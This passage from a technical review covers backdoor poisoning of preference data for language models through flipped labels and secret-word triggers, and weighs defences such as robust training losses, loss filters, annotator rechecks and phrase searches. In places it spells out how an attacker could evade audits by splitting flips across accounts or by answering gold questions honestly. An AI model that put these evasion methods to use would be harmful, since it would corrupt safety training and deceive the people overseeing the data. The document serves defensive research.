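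All three methods assume that the model's own predictions are mostly right on the flipped pairs. Early in training, a policy that has begun to refuse will give the flipped labels on triggered pairs a low probability, so these methods may slow the backdoor down. However, no correctly labelled pair contains the trigger, and once the policy has learned the trigger, it gives the flipped labels a high probability and the methods restore their weight. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to place high confidence in wrong labels. The language-model tests of all three methods used random flips or errors already in the data, so how much the methods would delay a backdoor is unknown.

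### A direct test against an attacker

Yang and colleagues, who devised the flip-search methods described earlier, built defences against them in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). The attacker may flip up to K labels but does not change the prompts. The defender has the altered data and knows an upper limit for K, but has no clean labels to check against.

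The main experiment did not fine-tune a language model. A small, frozen text encoder turned each answer into 384 numbers, and training adjusted one weight for each. The data were 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which comes from Reddit and isn't a safety data set. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels, a rate they describe as a severe stress test, in three ways:

- at random;
- by impact, taking the pairs whose two answers differ most in their features;
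- by target, searching for flips that steer the policy to the mirror image of the clean one, as far from the starting point but in the opposite direction.

The first defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest impact. Flipping a label reverses the direction in which a pair pushes the weights but doesn't change the size of the feature difference, so the impact ranking is the same with or without tampering. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Each defence also has a version that penalises moving far from the starting weights.

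The guarantee for Trim-K covers every possible choice of K flips out of N pairs. It limits how far the training gradient can stray from the gradient on clean data:

gradient error ≤ (error from removing clean pairs) + K/(N − K) × (highest impact among the remaining pairs)

For 30% flips, the factor K/(N − K) is 0.43. The bound on the error in the final weights is this sum divided by a number that measures how firmly the data determine the policy in its least certain direction. A rare phrase is such a direction because few pairs contain it, so the divisor is small and the bound is too loose to rule out a backdoor. The guarantee also fails if more than K labels are flipped.

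The next table shows how far each policy is from one trained with DPO on clean labels, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means no difference. For the flipped data, rDPO received the true flip rate of 30%.

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
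| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

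rDPO is the best method in the column for random flips and the worst in the column for targeted ones. At an assumed rate of 30% it multiplies every label's initial push by 2.5, including the pushes that the attacker has lined up in one direction. Dr. DPO fails for another reason. Once the policy has fitted the attacker's labels, the clean pairs that contradict them have the high losses, and those are the pairs that lose weight.

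Trim-K does very well against highest-impact flips because the attacker and defender use the same ranking, so it removes every flipped pair. The remaining 0.018 comes from training on 30% less data. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flips. The flip rate fell from 30% to 25%, but the policy did slightly worse than with no defence, presumably because Trim-K also removed about 28,000 clean pairs with a strong influence on training.

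WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for data that differ from the conditions of use, have the lowest scores under targeted flips. Their scores hardly vary between columns, and they are just as far from the clean policy when no labels are flipped. A method that kept the policy from learning much would have equally steady scores. The penalty also works partly by limiting what the policy learns, since it worsens the result on clean data by 0.069.

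This cost matters more at lower flip rates. A smaller experiment used 6,000 pairs from Anthropic HH and measured divergence over only the two answers in each held-out pair. With 5% targeted flips, divergence from the clean policy was 0.015 for DPO and 0.039 for every method with the penalty, so the defence did more damage than the attack. With 30% flips, it was 0.120 for DPO and about 0.07 for the methods with the penalty. Combining trimming with the penalty made almost no difference on this data set.

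The weak effect of 5% flips is consistent with the SAFER result, in which 0.5% was enough to weaken safety rankings. Here the attacker is trying to reverse the whole policy, and with 5% of the labels the search could cancel only about 30% of the push it needed to overcome. An attacker who only wants fewer refusals has a narrower goal, and achieving it would barely change the divergence measure.

Choosing K is another problem. In runs with a true attack rate of 20%, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought each policy closest to the clean one, and that K was 20% or more in only 15 of 36 cases. A real team has no clean policy to compare with, so it can't choose K this way. Yang and colleagues also tried a tiny neural network on top of the frozen encoder and got similar results. Nobody has yet run this comparison on a full language model, with triggers, or with refusals as the outcome.

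### Filtering by loss

Removing pairs with a high loss is an old way to filter out wrong labels. If most labels are right, the trained model should fit the wrong ones worst. The published version of *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Mistral 7B policy with 5% of its data poisoned, apparently with triggered flips. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss left most of the poisoned pairs in the data, whether they had been chosen at random or by either of two selection methods.

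By then the policy had learned the trigger, so the flipped labels no longer produced high loss. Removing the 10% of pairs with the *lowest* loss caught about 60% of those the attacker had selected by score gap. A clean policy separates these pairs most clearly, and the poisoned policy seems to have learned them just as clearly in reverse. The low-loss filter missed most of the flipped pairs selected at random or by gradient.

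Even in the successful case, the filter would delete about 4,250 of 42,537 pairs, some 1,280 of them poisoned and 2,970 clean. About 850 poisoned pairs would remain, four times the 212 that were enough in the most efficient attack on DPO.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried two other detectors that work on images. The first looks for poisoned examples that stand apart in the model's last-layer activity, but here they did not, even with a well-established backdoor. The second clusters pairs by their gradients and drops the unusual clusters, but the only clusters made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained one to five pairs each.

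*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) reports a more promising result for ordinary mistakes. Its loss, Hölder-DPO, gives extreme outliers almost no influence on training, so the trained model can still be used to detect them. The method identified the mislabelled pairs in controlled data sets, and removing the pairs it flagged in Anthropic HH improved several training methods. However, it may not flag triggered pairs that all agree with one another, because they may not look like outliers, for the reason given above.

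### Filtering by a trusted reward model

A reward model that has never been trained on the trigger treats "SUDO" as a stray word and still scores the refusal above the burglary advice. Its scores therefore contradict the label on a triggered flip, as they would for any other mislabelled pair. This makes disagreement with a trusted model a better way to detect these flips than the training loss of the model being fine-tuned.

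Such a filter would raise many false alarms. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models agreed with the labels on about 75% of unseen pairs. At that rate, a filter that flags every disagreement would catch about 159 of 212 flips but also flag some 10,600 clean pairs, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged pairs would be flips. Flagging only the widest disagreements should work better, particularly against an attacker who flips the clearest pairs.

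The trusted model also has to be trained on data that the attacker couldn't reach. Rando and Tramèr's reward model, poisoned with 5% triggered flips, would score about 72% of the attacker's labels as correct.

Bukharin and colleagues tested a filter of this type without a trusted model. They trained a DPO policy on all the data, dropped the pairs whose score gap was too small or contradicted the label, and trained again. The win rate rose from 57.7% to 62.6% on summaries but fell from 59.9% to 55.1% on Anthropic's dialogue data. R3M raised both win rates without removing any pairs.

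### Filtering by nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour filter checks each label against the labels of the most similar examples. For preference data, it would have to compare labels such as "the refusal won", because "chosen" has no fixed meaning across pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues mention the approach but did not test it, so what follows is only reasoning.

Whether the filter catches targeted flips depends on how it measures similarity. If it measures by topic, a burglary pair containing the secret word has ordinary burglary pairs as neighbours. With 212 flips spread over 42,537 pairs, fewer than one neighbour in 100 would also be flipped, so the pair would stand out. If the secret word dominates the measure, the neighbours are the other pairs containing it, which all have reversed labels, so the filter misses the flip. An attacker could also evade the filter without a secret word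 by flipping labels only within one narrow topic. Using two similarity measures, one of them on text with rare words removed, might catch some of these flips.

### Asking more annotators

Triggered flips should look very odd to a second annotator, because "SUDO" means nothing to someone who hasn't heard of it. Majority voting also weakens the link between the trigger and the flipped label. Suppose four dishonest annotators out of 70 put the trigger in all of the roughly 2,430 prompts they write, and two other annotators, drawn at random, vote alongside each prompt's author. If honest annotators always mark the refusal as safer, the attackers win the vote on about 210 pairs, nearly the number that reversed Rando and Tramèr's reward model. But the other 2,220 pairs still contain the trigger and now have correct labels, so only about 9% of the triggered pairs are flipped instead of 100%, which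 leaves little training signal for the model to treat the word as special.

Voting on labels works only if the team keeps the outvoted pairs with their corrected labels. It doesn't protect against someone who alters the data after the vote, and the team has to pay for each label three times.

Theoretical results on learning from many annotators are less encouraging. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under existing methods, a single labeller who misreports strategically can do arbitrarily large harm to the group's welfare. Any method that removes the incentive to misreport must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of labellers. But the paper's labellers want different things and try to pull the policy towards their own preferences. Honest annotators agree on most safety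 pairs, which is a much easier situation than the worst case.

Training can also weight pairs by how much annotators disagree about them. Huang, Zong and colleagues object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard methods treat a pair that divides annotators exactly like a unanimous one, and they propose a loss guided by reliability. This needs care with safety data because, as Lyu and Rahmani's annotations suggest, the pairs with the most disagreement are often borderline requests, where a policy most needs guidance.

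### Correct pairs that look wrong

Every filter in this section treats unusual pairs as suspect, but some unusual pairs are correct and important. In Shi and colleagues' data, for example, one prompt comes from a writer who wants to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. Its neighbours are prompts about real poison, which a model should refuse. A model that has mostly learned to refuse will have a high loss on the label that rewards helping the writer.

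Safety training on rare dangers is vulnerable in the same way. A filter that drops the worst-fitting 10% of the cleaned safety set in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* would remove 1,093 pairs, nearly five times the roughly 230 malware pairs in the set. The filter could also help an attacker by removing correct pairs. If 23 of the 230 malware labels are flipped and the filter removes 150 of the correct pairs because the model fits them poorly, the flip rate among malware pairs rises from 10% to 29%, while the flip rate for the whole set barely changes.

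## Which checks should come first?

A team with a fixed budget should start by recording who wrote and who labelled each pair, then have a second person recheck about 30 labels from every annotator. These checks are cheap and expose careless annotators and most lone attackers. An audit of randomly chosen pairs costs far more and would probably miss an attacker.

Suppose that ordinary error has made 20% of the labels wrong (an assumed figure) in the 42,537 pairs that Rando and Tramèr poisoned. An attacker then adds a secret word to 212 prompts (0.5%) and marks the more harmful answer as safer in each. About 42 of those labels would have been wrong anyway, so the error rate of the whole set rises only from 20% to 20.4%.

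### The same 212 flips, spread out or together

The number of labels a team must check to notice a rise in the error rate is roughly

checks needed ≈ 7.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / (rise in error rate)²

Here 0.2 is the ordinary error rate and 0.8 is the share of labels that are correct. The factor 7.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a rise of 0.4 percentage points, the formula gives about 78,000 checks, nearly twice as many labels as the set contains. Checking every pair would correct the flips, but the measured error rate of 20.4% would hardly prove tampering, because honest mistakes alone would make the rate vary by about 0.2 points between sets of this size.

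The calculation changes if the team knows where the pairs came from.

| Group that contains all 212 flips | Error rate in the group | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set, 42,537 pairs | 20.4% | 78,000 |
| One supplier's 20,000 pairs | 20.8% | 17,000 |
| One supplier's 2,000 pairs | 28.5% | 170 |
| One annotator's 400 pairs | 62.4% | 7 |

Halving the size of the group doubles the rise in its error rate and cuts the number of checks needed to a quarter. Seven checks per person are too few, because the team has to test about 106 annotators with 400 labels each and wants to avoid accusing honest ones. If the team checks 30 labels per person, an honest annotator will have about 6 wrong and the attacker about 19. If it then investigates everyone with 14 or more wrong labels, it catches the attacker 97% of the time and wrongly suspects someone in about one audit out of ten.

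That takes about 3,200 checks, which also find about 650 wrong labels that the team can correct. A random sample of 3,200 pairs would contain the same number of deliberate flips, about 16, but they would be scattered among 640 honest mistakes with nothing to connect them.

These figures assume that the checker is always right. If the checker is also wrong 20% of the time, a sample of 30 labels catches the attacker a little under half the time, and a sample of 60 about 85% of the time. An attacker is even harder to catch if they split the flips across several accounts. With four accounts making 53 flips each, every account has an error rate of 31%, and a sample of 30 flags any given one only about 5% of the time. To catch such an account 80% of the time, the team would have to check about 230 labels per annotator, or roughly 25,000 in all.

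The checks also need to continue throughout the labeling. Someone who labels honestly for a few weeks and then starts reversing labels would pass a test given only at the beginning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for honest annotators whose labels drift over time, and these would also help detect deliberate reversals.

### Why gold questions miss this attacker

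Many annotation projects mix gold questions, which are items with known answers, into each annotator's work. These are good at finding people who click at random or have misunderstood the instructions. But they miss an attacker who reverses labels only on prompts the attacker wrote. The team writes the gold questions without knowing the secret word, so the attacker can answer them all honestly and score as well as anyone else.

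If the attacker wrote 250 of their 400 prompts and took the other 150 from the team, about 88% of the labels on their own prompts would be wrong, compared with 20% on the team's. So the recheck should draw its 30 labels from the prompts that the annotator wrote.

A second opinion on a label should come from someone other than the original annotator, preferably someone who hasn't seen the first label. In an experiment by Wu, people chose between texts and the researcher secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Annotators reviewing their own labels might likewise approve a label that someone else had reversed.

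### What each check costs and catches

The table applies each check to the example. The costs are in human labels, because machine time is usually cheaper.

| Check | Extra human labels | Effect on honest mistakes | Effect on the 212 flips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 78,000 | Measures the average | Hardly ever reveals them | Hides differences between groups |
| Three labels per pair | 85,000 | Error rate falls from 20% to about 10% | About 76 remain | Misreadings that annotators share |
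| Gold questions, 30 per annotator | 3,200 | Finds careless annotators | None | Attackers who behave on the team's prompts |
| Recheck of 30 labels per annotator | 3,200 | Finds careless annotators | 97% chance of finding the attacker | Several accounts working together |
| Cap of 100 labels per person | None | Limits the harm from one person | At most 100 per account | One person with many accounts |
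| Separate writers and labellers | None for single prompts | None | A lone attacker can't label their own trigger | Flips that need no trigger |
| Records of origin | None | Make the other checks possible | Same | Don't show whether a label is right |
| Phrase search with a judge model | A few hundred | Finds topics with many errors | Very likely finds the phrase | Triggers that aren't phrases |
| Tests of the finished model | A few hundred | Find weak topics | Miss an unknown trigger | Come after training |

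Majority voting also weakens the trigger, as the previous section explained. If honest annotators err on 20% of pairs, voting cuts the flip rate among pairs with the secret word from 100% to 36%. A team can rarely afford two extra labels per pair for the whole set, though. Voting makes more sense for pairs on dangerous topics, where collecting three votes on each of 2,000 pairs requires 4,000 extra labels.

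Having one person write each prompt and another label the answers is a check that takes much less work. According to Rando and Tramèr, Bai and colleagues did not try it because one annotator per prompt had worked well. If nobody may label their own prompts, a lone attacker can put the secret word in prompts but can't flip any of the labels on them. Four attackers working together who put it into all 1,600 of their prompts would be assigned only about 46 of those prompts to label. Allowing for honest errors on the rest, the local flip rate would be 22%, far too low to reverse the preference. Long conversations take more work, because someone new has to read each one before judging the answers.

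Capping each person at 100 labels means hiring four times as many annotators, and rechecking 30 labels from each of them would take about 12,800 checks instead of 3,200. A cap also doesn't control which pairs a person labels. Someone who labels 400 pairs and can choose their own topics could label all 230 pairs in a topic. If software assigns the pairs at random, the same person gets about two of those 230.

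*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows how much the assignment of judges to answers can matter even when everyone judges honestly. The simulation used existing judgments of whether chatbot answers were safe, and an organizer who knew how each person had judged earlier answers. The organizer could choose who judged which answers, but not how many answers each person judged or how many judges each answer had. In one split of the data, the organizer's choices raised the share of answers that a model trained on the judgments flagged as unsafe from 15.64% to 72.37%, but in another the share rose only from 0% to 5.02%. On a separate task, rating hazards in road videos, making some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments weakened the organizer's influence.

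A phrase search works like the recheck per annotator but groups pairs by wording. A judge model trained on other data relabels all 42,537 pairs, and software counts, for every word and short phrase, how often the new labels differ from the recorded ones. If the judge is right 80% of the time, about 68 of 212 labels would differ for an ordinary phrase and about 170 of 212 for the secret word. That gap is about 15 standard deviations, large enough to stand out even among millions of phrases. If only 20 pairs contain the secret word, the expected counts are 6 and 16. Chance would then produce one or two equally suspicious phrases for every 100,000 tested, few enough for a person to check.

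This estimate assumes that the judge and the annotators make independent mistakes. Where they don't, the search will also flag ordinary words such as "chemistry", which are worth checking because they may reveal a topic that the annotators or the judge misread. The search won't find a date, a tone or a common expression used as a trigger, or flips that someone selected without changing the prompts.

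The finished model also needs testing. Honest mistakes and selected flips both affect ordinary requests, so refusal rates for each kind of harm can reveal the damage. A trigger is much harder to find this way because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes. A team that still has its training data can narrow the search by adding rare phrases from that data to harmful requests. Testing 2,000 phrases on 10 requests each produces 20,000 answers, most of which a classifier can check.

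Researchers are still working out how to test such searches. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, describes training a few hundred backdoored models to evaluate methods for recovering triggers. It argues that a defence needs to handle only the backdoors that a regular audit would miss. By that standard, an ordinary safety test would be enough for the flips in SAFER but not for Rando and Tramèr's secret word.

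### What standards and data suppliers ask for

The most detailed public rules come from China. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 as a voluntary national standard and lists data poisoning as a risk it addresses. Every safety label needs approval from at least one reviewer, who should not be the person who labelled the item. For each batch, annotators who did not work on it recheck a random sample. For each correction, the organizer records the old and new labels, who made them and when. People who leave or lose their qualification also lose access to the labelling system.

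If more than 5% of the safety labels fail review, the organizer has to discard the batch. How well this rule works in the example depends on what counts as a batch. If the whole set is one batch, 20% ordinary error would make it fail with or without an attack. If ordinary error were only 2%, the 212 flips would raise the rate to about 2.5%, and the set would pass. If each annotator's work were its own batch, the attacker's 400 labels would fail because more than half of them are wrong.

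The standard also recommends at least 200 safety examples for each main kind of risk. With that many, a 20% rate of random errors has practically no chance of reversing most of the labels on a topic, though it sometimes can with only five. The standard also forbids unsafe content in the preferred answer of a safety pair. By GPT-4o-mini's count, 82% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF would break such a rule, although the model used a different definition of risk from the Chinese standard's. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated a draft of the standard, notes that it also treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem.

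The standard doesn't limit how much one person may label, and it doesn't require different people to write prompts and judge answers. An annotator could therefore plant a trigger even if the organizer follows the standard, and the organizer would be relying on the reviewer to notice the reversed label.

A companion standard from April 2025 requires developers to attach metadata about origin to their training and fine-tuning data, including web addresses and the names of data sets and organizations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. This metadata is enough to calculate an error rate for each source, but not for each annotator.

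Huang and colleagues estimated how reliable individual annotators were in two public data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref identifies each annotator by a code, but HelpSteer2 does not. For HelpSteer2, they used each annotation's position in the list as a rough substitute, which they say may make the estimates less precise. A buyer of preference data can avoid this problem by asking in the contract for annotator codes, which don't have to reveal names.

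No leading laboratory appears to have published equally detailed rules for checking its annotators, so it is hard to say how common any of these checks are in the industry.

### The case for fixing honest mistakes first

In the example, honest mistakes are certain to be present and outnumber deliberate flips by 40 to 1. They also cluster in particular kinds of pairs, where they can change how often a model refuses. The choice of annotators matters too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, but 212 flips could not shift the average by nearly that much.

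Attacks of this kind, by contrast, are so far known only from experiments. No public report appears to describe a deployed model that someone weakened by reversing preference labels. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* checked analyst reports and surveys and found no figure for how often data poisoning of any kind happens. Vectra AI sells security products, so it would have good reason to quote such a figure if one existed.

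The closest public case is probably xAI's Grok 4. Lakera, another security company, reports that typing "!Pliny", the handle of a well-known jailbreaker, was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Lakera thinks the likely cause was the large number of jailbreak prompts on X that ended up in its training data. If so, the trigger came from public posts, and checking preference labels would not have prevented it.

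Poisoning can also fail after it reaches the training data. Rando and Tramèr found that PPO resisted triggered flips until they made up about 5% of the pairs, a share they call likely impractical. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an attack that poisoned 10% of the pairs so that a model trained with DPO would express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded in 30% of cases with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. The models had learned to prefer the poisoned answer when comparing two, but often didn't write such answers themselves.

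*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) raises two more general objections: researchers rarely justify the assumption that an attacker can alter the training data directly, and later training can overwrite the poison. The first objection is strong against the most efficient attacks, which need a model trained on a clean copy of the data. It is weaker against an annotator who writes and labels their own prompts, because the job already gives them direct access to the training data.

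The objection that later training will overwrite the poison depends on when the poison enters. In the paper's example, it enters during instruction tuning and preference training then overwrites it. Flipped preference pairs enter during preference training, so there may be little training left to dilute them. Even if more training follows, it may not remove them. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic on other backdoors, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors already in a model.

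The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer might never notice a successful backdoor. Some people want to corrupt AI models, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports. Attackers already use some of the channels that distribute preference data. Vectra AI mentions that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, which also hosts many preference data sets.

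### How the order changes with the source of the labels

A team that employs its own annotators doesn't have to choose at first, because rechecking 30 labels per person helps find both honest mistakes and deliberate flips. After that, the money is better spent on honest mistakes. The 3,200 checks already show roughly which topics have the most errors, except for rare topics. A topic with 230 pairs gets only about 17 of the checks, so dangerous topics need extra ones, followed by second and third labels wherever the error rate is high. Meanwhile, the team can separate writers from labellers, assign pairs at random and search for phrases, since these steps need few human labels.

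Before removing an annotator, the team should read the disputed labels. A high error rate only means that the annotator often disagrees with the checker, and on subjects such as hate speech the annotator may have understood something the checker missed.

Teams that train on feedback from anonymous users should check for attacks first. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a user can do with only prompts and votes. The user asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true answer or a false one, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on such votes with KTO, a method that learns from approvals and disapprovals of single responses instead of from pairs. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model picked a false financial headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without poisoning.

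The effect was less consistent when the model wrote its own answers. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, it wrote insecure code in 60% of programming tasks, but it produced false facts and headlines only with far more poisoned examples. Even with 5,000 out of 10,000, the model stated the falsehood in only 16% of its answers. DPO was also less affected, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues did not test refusals, so their results show that ordinary users can influence a model through feedback, but not that they can switch off its safety training.

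For such a team, most of the checks on annotators are useless. If 212 accounts supply one flip each, no account has enough labels to estimate an error rate, and a cap per account doesn't stop them. A service also can't easily give its users gold questions. The phrase search still works because it depends on what the pairs have in common, whoever sent them. It is even safer to keep the users' prompts, discard their votes and have the team's own annotators judge the answers. That requires one label per pair, so a team might do it only for prompts about serious harm and use the votes for matters of style.

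A team that downloads a public data set can compare its copy with the original release, line by line, and find every label that someone changed in between, without any new human labeling. This comparison can't find errors that were already in the original. If the data set has no annotator codes, the best ways to look for those errors are the phrase search and a recheck of the dangerous topics.

When one language model produces all the labels, its error rate is the error rate of the whole set, so the team should group its checks by topic and by the kind of answer that won. In Lyu and Rahmani's comparison, most of the judge model's disagreements with their rules apparently involved refusals that counted as justified under the rules. A sample of 30 such pairs would probably reveal this pattern. Their method also stores the answers and rules behind each label, so a team can trace a suspicious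 group of labels to, say, one misread question about step-by-step instructions. Lyu and Rahmani stress that these records show how a label was produced, not whether it is correct, so a person still has to read the pairs.
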